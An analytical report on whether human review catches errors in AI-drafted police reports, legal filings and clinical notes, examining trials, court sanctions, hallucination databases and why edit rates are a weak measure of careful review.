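The estimate in the first row is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. The researchers had planned for a standard deviation of 47 minutes, but it was over 500 in the full data, presumably because some officers left reports open across shifts. The estimates in the other rows are far more precise, but they would miss any time saved on the longest reports. An analysis of all 755 reports on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of extreme values, is compatible with anything from a 20% decrease in time to a 20% increase. A further comparison of 6,084 reports from a year of data also found no significant effect.

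These results are hard to reconcile with the time savings users report. Axon advertised a saving of 82%, a figure that Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* traces to officers' own estimates in Fort Collins, Colorado. According to KQED, the same department found that a report took an average of eight minutes with the tool and 23 without, a saving of 65%. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu*, by July 2026 Axon was claiming, based on customer surveys, that the tool had saved about 300,000 hours over 600,000 reports, which is about half an hour per report. In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Ian Adams, who led the trial, says about half the Manchester officers who used the tool believed it had saved them time.

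The reason Draft One didn't save time is less clear. Techdirt, a technology blog, says officers spent a lot of time removing irrelevant details, correcting inaccuracies and adding missing facts. In Anchorage, where police tried Draft One for 90 days, reviewing drafts also used up some of the time saved, according to Alaska Public Media's *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports* (2024). But the paper's trial recorded only start and finish times, and the paper suggests other explanations. Officers already used templates for common incidents, and much of the work is entering data about people and property, which Draft One didn't do. Time spent editing would at least mean officers were working on the drafts, but if data entry took the time instead, the trial doesn't show how carefully they reviewed them.

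### Two blinded studies of quality

Adams and other researchers later asked 92 supervisors to judge 80 reports from a randomised trial. The supervisors, all sergeants or above, had been approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. Twenty of the reports were written with Draft One, according to the ACLU. The supervisors didn't know which, and their guesses were no better than chance.

The supervisors' overall quality ratings did not differ reliably between the two kinds of report, but they rated the AI-assisted ones lower for accuracy (p = 0.038). Adams told the ACLU that the difference would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. This evidence is suggestive but not firm, because if the six ratings were independent, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one would reach significance by luck. The study also stresses that all six favoured the reports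 written without AI, which would happen about 3% of the time by chance. That figure also assumes independence, but a reader who dislikes a report will probably mark it down for several things at once.

Supervisors approved about 22% of reports with or without AI assistance, even though they rated the AI-assisted ones as less complete, a weakness one would expect in text based only on audio. The equal approval rates don't fit well with the ACLU's conclusion that the AI's polished style didn't fool experienced managers.

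The low approval rate also complicates measuring edits. If supervisors send most reports back, officers will edit them again after signing the first version. A department that compares the draft only with the approved version will credit the officer with corrections that a sergeant requested.

Axon's own double-blind study was more favourable. Twenty-four outside experts rated 59 reports written by officers alone and 59 that officers had edited from drafts by Draft One. Two experts scored each report from 1 to 5.

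| Average score | Officer alone | Draft One, edited |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |

Only the differences in terminology and coherence were statistically significant. Axon selected the reports from customers who share data with it and matched them roughly by length and type of incident. It did not randomly assign officers to use the tool, so the Draft One users may already have been better writers.

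*Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) presents the same average scores, to two decimal places, as an evaluation of 113 pairs of reports. This is almost certainly the same study, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

Neither study checked the reports against the recordings. Axon's scale had no rating for accuracy, so a report could score 5 on all five measures while naming the wrong person as the attacker. The supervisors in Adams's study rated how accurate a report seemed, which depends on things like internal contradictions and missing detail. A false but plausible sentence would pass both tests. Praise from prosecutors has the same problem. According to the US Justice Department's COPS Office, prosecutors in Boulder, Colorado, told the police chief that they were impressed with the reports.

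### Errors in real drafts

The best-known error, which is also the least dangerous, occurred in Heber City, Utah. *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background, and the draft said that an officer had turned into a frog. Sims writes in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated* that the officer noticed the error before submitting the report. In East Palo Alto, an officer interviewed a girl in Spanish, which Draft One didn't then understand, and the draft confused who was speaking and who was related to whom. The officer told KQED that such mistakes were easy to correct.

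Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, describe a much more worrying example from Australia. The draft included a claim that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but in the footage she said there had been no threats. The false sentence was fluent and fitted the rest of the story, unlike the one about the frog. The reviewing officer caught the error, but was testing the tool on an old case and so had a reason to look for mistakes.

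According to DonanımHaber, prosecutors in King County, Washington, who refuse AI-assisted police reports, say the software sometimes confuses witnesses' names or adds officers who weren't at the scene. It isn't clear whether officers had already signed the reports with those errors. Accounts of such errors come mostly from people who caught them, so they can't show how many were missed.

An uncaught error may never be challenged in court, because most US convictions come from guilty pleas. A Lafayette police captain wrote in a July 2024 email, obtained for Mother Jones' *Government documents show police disabling AI oversight tools* (2025), that he could "almost guarantee" that Draft One reports had been used in plea deals. His department had turned off the automatic disclosure, so a defendant might not have known to ask about the software.

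### Planted errors and minimum edits

Besides the minimum-edit setting, Axon offers one that inserts obvious errors for the officer to remove. In the records Mother Jones examined, almost all the departments had turned such features off.

Police in Warren, Michigan, review AI drafts that contain deliberately planted errors, and they must write at least 10% of each narrative. One draft, shown in WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, said that the main suspect had been cleared by "a convincing alibi involving a time loop". The 10% minimum doesn't show how much of a draft Warren's officers typically change.

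An officer who finds the planted sentence about a time loop has read that sentence, but may still miss a threat the software invented. Similarly, translators who caught an invented addition mostly missed swapped numbers. Departments that keep first drafts should exclude the planted sentences from both the edit rate and any count of the software's errors.

In a Phoenix, Arizona, pilot running from October to December 2026, every draft contains a planted error that the officer has to find before signing, according to ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program*. If the system enforces this, the catch rate for planted errors in signed reports will be 100% by design. Recording how often officers try to sign with the error still there would be more informative. The department's published measures include overtime, response times, arrests and report-writing time, but not edits or accuracy.

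## Court filings and other legal documents

An invented case in a court filing is easier to trace to the software than a mistake in a police report, where an outsider usually can't tell whether the software or the officer made it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) note in *Who Checks the Citations?* that fabricated citations were rare before language models. One in a recent brief therefore very probably began as an error in the AI draft, and the person who signed the brief left it in. Anyone can confirm the error by looking up the case, without the draft or the lawyer's cooperation, although proving that a case doesn't exist can take a while.

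### What the signature certifies

In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 requires the lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer, to sign every pleading, motion and other paper. The signer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the paper has no improper purpose such as delay, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after further investigation.

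The test is objective, so a signer's sincere belief that a case was real is no defence. *AI Sanction Cases Archive* (2025) describes a Colorado decision in which a magistrate judge found that people representing themselves had violated the rule, because relying on nonexistent authority was not objectively reasonable.

A retained error isn't always a violation. A lawyer who reads a case carefully and still misstates its holding (what the court decided) may well have made a reasonable inquiry. That is much harder to argue when the case is invented, because a basic search would have exposed it.

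The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each over a set of filings with more than two dozen fake citations and factual misrepresentations, according to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* The court wrote that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified". Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, describes a model rule that New York judges have been able to adopt since June 2026. Under the rule, a signature certifies careful review of AI-assisted text. Williams adds that this certificate makes the signer responsible for the filing but doesn't show that the review was effective.

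### The count of court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of AI hallucinations in legal filings. The list had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court "explicitly found (or implied)" that a party relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out mere allegations, though Charlotin made a judgment call to include some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. Each entry is one decision, which can cover many errors. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, lists ten instances of fabricated case law, one of false quotation and seven of misrepresented cases.

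Most entries don't involve a professional. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 US entries. Of these, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by the download date. Many end in a warning, and only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction.

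The total may now be growing more slowly. Charlotin lists 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. But some of the decline may reflect late reporting. The November figures imply about 1,400 cases up to the end of March, while in early April KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) gave his total as just over 1,200. If the quarters refer to the dates of the decisions, as they seem to, nearly 200 decisions reached the list late, and the counts for the most recent quarters will rise too.

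Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement up to late 2025. They gave 92 drafting prompts to eight successive versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of citations that were fabricated or mismatched was about 25% for early versions, 1.2% for the best version from 2024 and 6.6% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI has released newer models since, so Charlotin may be right about 2026.

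### Where the checking failed

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana personal injury case in which a lawyer used the chatbot Claude to write a motion. His law clerk found fabricated quotations in the draft, and the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

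The software made the changes between the first draft and the filed motion, but an analyst comparing the two might mistake them for the lawyer's corrections. An edit log for legal work therefore has to record whether a person or a program made each change.

The lawyers in *Mata* also relied on ChatGPT to check its own output. When the court and the other side challenged their citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

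Straight Arrow News reports that in a Kansas case, one lawyer used ChatGPT to help write briefs and three others signed them without checking. The judge fined the four a total of $12,000. If four signers each independently caught 60% of the errors, fewer than 3% would remain, but that calculation doesn't hold if each signer assumes that someone else has read the cases.

According to Williams, a lawyer in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case, filed hallucinated material even though their firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output independently. Currier (2026), quoting the ABA Journal, reports that both sides had filed briefs with AI-generated mistakes. The judge disqualified all four lawyers in June 2026.

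### Two judges' orders

In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained similar errors. Both explained what had happened in letters written for Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee.

Neals (2025), a judge in New Jersey, writes that a law school intern used ChatGPT for research on an opinion in a securities case. His chambers banned this, but he had told staff only verbally. Drafts normally went through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but an early draft of this opinion skipped them and appeared on the court's docket on 30 June 2025. It stayed there for about three weeks, until defence lawyers wrote to point out its mistakes.

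Judge Wingate of Mississippi (2025) describes almost the same sequence. A law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft a temporary restraining order. An early version went onto the docket on 20 July without the usual review. The defendants asked the court to clarify or correct it, and a replacement appeared on 23 July.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the orders misquoted state law, mentioned people who weren't in the case and attributed fake quotations to defendants.

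The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* says the judges approved the orders, but the judges' letters say the drafts had not been through review. Neither letter says who put the draft on the docket or whether the judge had read it. If the letters are right, the orders are evidence of poor version control, but they don't show how many errors the normal review would have caught.

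KIOS reports that a Nebraska lawyer whose brief cited fictitious cases similarly told his state's supreme court that he had uploaded a working draft by mistake. He also denied using AI. The justices weren't convinced and referred him for discipline. In both situations, a log of who had reviewed which version, and when, would have been better evidence than anyone's recollection.

Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and staff attach a printed copy of each cited case. The printouts should stop fabricated citations, since a case that doesn't exist can't be printed, but someone still has to read them to catch a misstated holding.

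### What the count cannot show

The database can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have drafted with AI. US entries for lawyers may have risen because more lawyers use AI, because they check it less, or because courts look harder for mistakes. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which a detector flagged about 1% as containing AI-generated text in 2023 and 18% in 2026. Even if the detector is accurate, these figures can't be used to estimate the total number of AI-drafted filings, because the sample excludes state courts and later briefs. The detector also wouldn't flag a filing that a lawyer wrote by hand around a fake citation from a chatbot.

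The list also depends on what opponents and judges notice. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a foreclosure appeal in which the opposing lawyer found six nonexistent cases in the opening brief. Misstated holdings are harder to find because the checker has to read the opinion closely, not just search for the case. The next table lists the errors that Liu and colleagues planted in legal excerpts and the share that GPT-5 found when it could search for the sources. The last row adds an error they did not test.

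| Error | What the checker has to do | Share found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case, or wrong case name | Look up the citation | Found reliably |
| Altered quotation | Compare it with the opinion | 95% |
| Misrepresented holding | Read and interpret the opinion | 83% |
| Wrong page number | Find the passage in the right edition | 53% |
| Missing authority | Search the law independently | Not tested |

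GPT-5's published scores imply that more than half of its flags were false alarms. The share would probably be higher in ordinary briefs, because errors should be rarer there than in the test.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters then listed in the database (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it doesn't support. Some of these errors probably came to light only because a fake case in the same filing made the judge read everything else. If so, a brief with one misstated holding and no invented cases is much more likely to escape notice, and the database understates how common such briefs are.

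### Missing authority

Reading a brief doesn't reveal a missing precedent, just as reading a clinic note doesn't reveal a missing symptom. Williams argues that lawyers can find the omission only by redoing the work the tool was supposed to do, so reviewing the output can't satisfy their duty "even in principle". His example is AI-generated filings in New York that omit controlling decisions of the Appellate Division, the state's intermediate appeals court.

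Lawyers can draw on their own knowledge and outside research when reviewing a draft. A specialist will often notice that the leading case is missing. A lawyer new to the field can search for controlling authority on each issue, or use a citator (a service that lists later decisions citing a case), in much less time than it takes to write a brief. Another option Williams lists is to split the task and use the tool only for parts the lawyer can verify. For example, she can do the research herself, have the software draft from her list of cases, and check the draft against that list.

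These checks show that a reviewer can find some omissions in principle, but most of the practical problem remains. The checks require new research, which uses up some of the time the software saved. They also work better for missing cases than for missing issues. If the draft never mentions that the claim was filed too late, a lawyer who researches only the issues in the draft won't look for authority on deadlines. To catch the omission, she would have to list the issues herself before reading the draft. Legal databases also won't contain facts that only the client knows.

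A reviewer can sometimes detect a missing authority because the model has cited something else in its place. Demir gave models passages from court opinions and asked them to pick the holding for which a case was being cited. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, the right holding wasn't among the options, so the correct answer was "none". Six text-generating models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions, although they ran on low reasoning settings and might do better on higher ones. A reviewer who reads the substituted case and sees that it doesn't fit has caught a false statement and has a reason to look for the right case.

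### What a firm would have to record

Neither Williams nor Liu and colleagues give measured edit rates for contracts, briefs or memoranda. The trials with law students compared finished assignments with each other rather than drafts with their final versions. Williams quotes a New York guide that tells legal aid organisations to track the share of outputs accepted on first review, but he warns that a high share may only reflect a lenient reviewer.

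Besides the drafts, final versions and records of discarded drafts that any edit rate needs, a firm would have to keep:

- the type of document, and the author of each change, with associates, partners and software kept apart;
- a list of every citation in the draft and the final version, with a note of whether the case exists, the quotation and page are right, and the holding supports the sentence;
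- a list of the issues and controlling authorities, which another lawyer compiles without seeing the draft.

The citation list should treat the sentence and its citation separately. Vaquill describes an Oregon case in which lawyers deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law that relied on them. The court refused to treat the deletion as a correction and called it a coverup.

As an easy extra check for omissions in litigation, a firm can count the controlling authorities that appear in the opponent's brief or the court's decision but not in its own filing, though this will miss any that nobody found. Contracts have no equivalent check, so the firm should compare the contract with what the client asked for and what the parties had agreed. It should use the version that left its office, because later changes are mostly negotiation.

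The firm would need only a fairly small sample to measure how often reviewers catch fabricated citations. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.6%, 40 drafts with 40 citations each would contain about 105 fabricated or mismatched ones, enough for a useful estimate. If a tool made fewer errors, the firm would need more drafts.

Some firms will hesitate to keep this material because an opponent might demand it. According to Williams, at least one New York court has held that a litigant's prompts are protected as trial preparation, but only conditionally.

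## Whether edit rates show that review is working

The best argument for using edit rates to monitor reviewers is sound but limited. A reviewer who signs a draft unchanged leaves any errors in place. If the software makes an error in one draft out of five, and a clinician signs 200 of its drafts in a row without changing a word, about 40 of those documents are probably wrong. A clinician who never changes anything in such a set either isn't checking the drafts or isn't acting on what they find.

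### How much an unedited draft reveals

A single unedited draft is weak evidence of careless review, because careful reviewers also leave good drafts alone. Suppose half of a clinic's reviewers read carefully and change 25% of their drafts, while the other half sign everything unread. An unedited draft then has a 57% chance of coming from a careless reviewer (100 ÷ 175), only slightly higher than the 50% chance before seeing the draft. Ten unedited drafts in a row from one person raise the chance to 95%, since a careful reviewer would do that only 5.6% of the time (0.75<sup>10</sup>).

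A run of unedited drafts becomes weaker evidence of carelessness as the software improves. If careful reviewers need to change only 2% of drafts, the chance that a reviewer is careless is only 55% after ten unedited drafts in a row, and it takes about 146 in a row to reach 95%. A hospital that sets an alert for ten unedited drafts and never revises it will flag a growing number of careful reviewers as the drafts get better.

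An audit of the drafts makes the unedited share more useful. If the hospital knows what share of drafts contain an error, it can calculate the smallest possible share of documents that reviewers signed with one:

minimum share signed with an error = share of drafts with an error + unedited share − 100%

If 60% of drafts contain an error and reviewers leave 70% unedited, at least 30% of the documents went out unedited with an error in them. But if 31% of drafts contain an error, as in the census of three AI scribes, that minimum stays at zero until the unedited share passes 69%. The physicians in the Davis pilot left only 15% of their notes unedited, so this calculation gives no information about them. It can identify reviewers who approve too many drafts unchanged, but it can't show that other reviewers are catching errors.

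### Who uses edit rates, and for what

Axon says its minimum-edit setting for police reports exists "to ensure that users are reading and revising" the drafts. Departments can also choose a softer version, in which a pop-up recommends an amount of editing but lets the officer submit the report without it. Edit rates are a better measure of review under the softer version, because a compulsory minimum itself changes how much officers edit.

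On a 300-word report, a 10% minimum is 30 words. An officer who fixes the draft's only error by changing five words has to change another 25 before the system accepts the report. Needless changes can introduce errors, as about one in eight of those made by the Finnish translation students did. A department with a compulsory minimum should check whether its reports cluster just above the threshold, which would suggest that officers are padding their edits.

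Two general papers on AI oversight are more cautious. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often reviewers reject or correct outputs, why they reject them and how long they spend, but warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well. A plain count of overrides treats good and bad corrections alike. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes looking at "override quality", along with how often reviewers escalate a problem and whether they could actually change the outcome.

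Official guidance for hospitals mostly relies on measures other than edit rates. NHS England tells organisations using ambient scribes to make sure users review and approve every output, and to audit clinical documentation continually. It also wants them to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. NHS England identifies automation bias as a risk but sets no target for editing. It plans to publish support for evaluation and monitoring during 2026 and 2027.

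The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US non-profit, doesn't include edit rate among its recommended measures for ambient scribes. It calls for clinicians to review and sign off 100% of notes, and for measuring the share of notes with a clinically significant error. Its target for finalised notes is zero "known" errors of this kind at sign-off. A clinic that never audits its notes can easily meet that target because it may not know of its errors, so the figure means little without the number of notes audited.

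Other people use edits to judge the software. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, a study at NYU Langone Health, treated less editing as a sign of better drafts. Jeong and colleagues want to train drafting models on clinicians' edits, after filtering out edits that the model's input can't support. The vendor's figure in the Davis pilot, the percentage of words retained, can also be used to judge the software, and a vendor will naturally present a high percentage as a good result.

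### Two readings of the same fall

If a hospital's edit rate falls from 9% to 6% over six months, the team that bought the software will probably report that the drafts have improved, while the safety team may conclude from the same dashboard that clinicians have stopped checking.

Each team explains the fall in edit rates by assuming that the other possible cause hasn't changed. The fall shows that drafts have improved only if clinicians are checking as carefully as before, and it shows that checking has worsened only if drafts contain as many errors as before. Training software on edits relies on the same assumption about clinicians. If a clinician signs a wrong dose without reading it, the dose enters the training data as acceptable text.

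### Why catching errors barely changes the edit rate

If 100 drafts of 300 words each contain 20 errors in total, and fixing each error means changing five words, a reviewer who corrects every error and nothing else changes 100 of the 30,000 words, an edit rate of 0.33%. A second reviewer rewords 9% of the text for style, which matches the median edit rate in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, but catches none of the errors. This reviewer changes 2,700 words, 27 times as many as the first, and signs drafts that still contain all 20 errors.

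Five words per error is a high estimate. Correcting "do" to "don't", an example from the physician Rebecca Andrews in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, changes only one word.

Most reviewers do some rewording, so a more realistic comparison is between two groups that both reword 9% of the text. If one group also catches every error and the other catches none, their edit rates are 9.33% and 9%. Edit rates vary widely between documents, with a standard deviation of 16.6 percentage points for the AI drafts in the NYU study, so a hospital would need about 39,000 independent notes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. An auditor could detect the difference between the groups by checking a few dozen drafts against the recordings.

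The edit rate combines several quantities:

words changed = (draft errors × catch rate × words per correction) + words changed for preference + words added or changed because the software lacked context

The edit rate is this count divided by the number of words drafted. The count already includes introduced errors, since each is also an edit. The next table starts with a worse scribe, which makes 120 errors in 100 drafts of 300 words each. Reviewers catch half of these errors and edit five words to correct each one. The other rows show four changes that each reduce the edit rate from 9% to 8.5%.

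| What happened | Words changed for errors | For preference | For missing context | Edit rate | Retained errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300 | 1,800 | 600 | 9.0% | 60 |
| Software makes half as many errors | 150 | 1,800 | 600 | 8.5% | 30 |
| Reviewers catch half as many | 150 | 1,800 | 600 | 8.5% | 90 |
| Software adopts the house style | 300 | 1,650 | 600 | 8.5% | 60 |
| Software gets access to test results | 300 | 1,800 | 450 | 8.5% | 60 |

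The edit rate is the same in the last four rows, but retained errors range from 30 to 90. Sorting the edits by purpose would identify the change of house style and the new access to test results. It would not distinguish better software from worse checking, because those two rows match in every column except the last. Telling them apart requires counting the errors in the drafts, including those nobody edited.

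This limits what we can conclude from studies that classify edits. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports many factual edits, which is evidence that editing is not mostly cosmetic, but those edits could come from careful reviewers or from very bad drafts.

### Studies that measured editing and errors

There is little evidence on how the editing of a document relates to the errors left in it. The NYU study provides the closest evidence for clinical summaries written by a language model. The researchers took 100 hospital admissions, each with two summaries of the stay, one written by a physician for the real record and one drafted by the model. Ten resident physicians edited both versions without being told who had written them. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary. Senior hospital physicians then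 compared the edited versions.

Residents changed 31.5% of the AI summaries on average and 44.8% of the physicians' summaries. The edited AI versions were more complete, but raters judged them to have more confabulations (invented or mistaken statements). The raters thought the physician's version was freer of confabulations in 52 of 200 comparisons, though usually only slightly, and preferred the AI version in 19. They saw no difference in the other 129.

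So the summaries with less editing were slightly less accurate. The detailed counts suggest why the edit rate didn't reveal this. Residents removed about as many characters from the AI summaries as from the physicians' (396 and 422), but added far fewer (197 and 359). The AI drafts needed less editing mainly because they had fewer gaps to fill, which is consistent with their higher ratings for completeness but is little evidence of accuracy.

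This is moderate evidence that a lower edit rate can accompany more errors, but weak evidence about why. Nobody counted the confabulations before editing, so the physicians' summaries may have started with fewer. The three-minute limit was tight, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have increased the number of errors that residents left in. The software also dated from 2023 and worked from summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Most importantly, the study compares AI drafts with physicians' drafts, so it doesn't show whether the AI summaries that residents edited least kept the most errors. The researchers could check this with their existing data, since every AI summary has an edit distance and two ratings.

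*Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), an older experiment, linked editing to errors in individual notes. Clinicians listened to recordings of 57 mock consultations and corrected five notes for each, one of which the consulting doctor had written. They also listed every incorrect statement and omission they found. The design can show how much work a given number of errors creates for someone who has the audio and is looking for mistakes, but not how many errors reviewers miss. The same person edited each note and listed its errors, so any error they overlooked is missing from both the edits and the list.

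In the simulation with drafted patient messages, which measured missed errors, reviewers who edited a draft did not reliably remove its error. The translation experiments also measured missed errors, and their results were mixed.

Even a clear reduction in errors can be credited to the wrong person. O'Kane and colleagues write that human review cut clinically significant errors in dictated notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from the study by Zhou and colleagues, in which professional transcriptionists made most of that reduction before the physicians saw the notes. Measuring the effect of a physician's review requires comparing the final note with the draft the physician received.

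### When an edit rate is informative

Edit rates are easiest to interpret when the drafts contain known errors. If researchers plant an error and the reviewer signs the draft unchanged, the reviewer missed it. The share of drafts left unedited is therefore a minimum for the share of errors missed, since a reviewer can also edit a draft without fixing the error. In the simulation with patient messages, the true share was well above that minimum. Researchers who know where the error is can instead check directly whether the reviewer fixed it.

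A planted error also has to resemble one that the software would make. Axon can plant silly sentences in police reports, but these don't resemble the software's own errors, and the ACLU (2024) quotes the company's chief executive admitting that feedback from agencies was generally "not-great". The sentences appear only after the officer inserts the draft into the report, not in the preview, so an officer who has already read the preview must at least look at the text again.

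A better test is to randomly give reviewers either a correct or an incorrect version of the same sentence. Suppose the sentence states a dose, and reviewers change the sentence in 60% of drafts where the dose is wrong and 10% of drafts where it is right. The difference of 50 percentage points measures how much the error affects how often they edit the sentence. Someone who rewrites everything would score zero (100% − 100%), and so would someone who changes nothing. Researchers would still need to check that the edited sentences give the right dose.

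Randomly assigning ordinary drafts to reviewers helps too. If ten radiologists are randomly assigned X-rays from the same queue, and one edits far less than the others over several hundred reports, unusually good drafts probably aren't the reason. The radiologist may just care less about style, so a colleague should check some of the reports against the images before anyone draws a conclusion. Random assignment works for a shared queue of images or messages, but not for visit notes, because only the clinician who met the patient can review them properly.

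A fall in editing over time is informative if someone has measured the quality of the drafts and found that it hasn't changed. A hospital can run each new version of the software on the same set of recordings and count the errors. It should also audit new drafts, since the patients and the way clinicians speak may have changed. Small audits aren't enough to show that quality is constant. If 100 drafts contain 20 errors, the underlying rate could be from about 12 to 31 per 100, and if a second sample has only 10 errors, the difference could still be due to chance.

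Even if the quality of the drafts hasn't changed, a lower edit rate may mean that reviewers have stopped rewording but still correct errors. The hospital would have to check which kinds of edits had declined. It would be welcome if reviewers were saving time by no longer changing "doing okay" to "stable", but alarming if they were correcting fewer doses.

### Figures to publish together

At minimum, a useful report gives the draft error rate, the catch rate by severity, the number of introduced errors, the share of drafts left unedited and the edit rate, with a denominator for each. The table shows these figures for an invented clinic where 20 clinicians use an ambient scribe for a month. Two raters checked a random sample of 200 signed notes and their drafts against the audio.

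| Figure | Result | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts opened | 900 (90%) | 1,000 drafts produced |
| Drafts used | 800 (89%) | 900 drafts opened |
| Unedited share | 25% | 800 drafts used |
| Median edit rate (middle half) | 8% (2% to 20%) | 800 drafts used; Levenshtein distance ÷ words in draft |
| Draft errors | 40, of which 10 serious | 200 audited drafts |
| Catch rate, serious errors | 60% | 10 serious draft errors |
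| Catch rate, minor errors | 30% | 30 minor draft errors |
| Introduced errors | 3, of which 1 serious | 200 audited notes |
| Errors in signed notes | 28, of which 5 serious | 200 audited notes |

The clinicians caught 15 of the 40 draft errors, including 6 serious ones, and left 25. They also introduced 3, which brings the total to the 28 in the last row. The clinic should also report separate catch rates for errors of commission and omission.

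The clinic should also publish the uncertainty. Catching six of ten serious errors is compatible with a true catch rate of 26% to 88%. If the five serious errors in signed notes were in five different notes, 2.5% of signed notes had a serious error, with a range of about 0.8% to 5.7%. Across all 800 notes each month, that is about 20 with a serious error, but possibly as few as 7 or as many as 46. The ranges are calculated as if the notes were independent, but the notes come from only 20 clinicians, so the true uncertainty is larger.

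CHAI recommends a safety review whenever a finalised note turns out to contain an error that could cause moderate or severe harm. The clinic would review the five it found, but about 15 more are probably in notes it didn't audit. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track AI's role in research and development, suggests recording when people discover each defect in the software's output: during review, after review but before use, or later. A clinic could do the same by recording whether a clinician, an auditor or the next doctor to read the note found the error.

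One more breakdown costs nothing once the audit is done, and it tests the edit rate directly. Suppose the audited notes divide like this:

| | Notes | Draft errors | Caught | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed unedited | 50 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Edited | 150 | 34 | 15 | 19 |

A manager who checked only the unedited notes would find 6 of the 25 retained errors. The other 19 are in notes that a clinician had edited.
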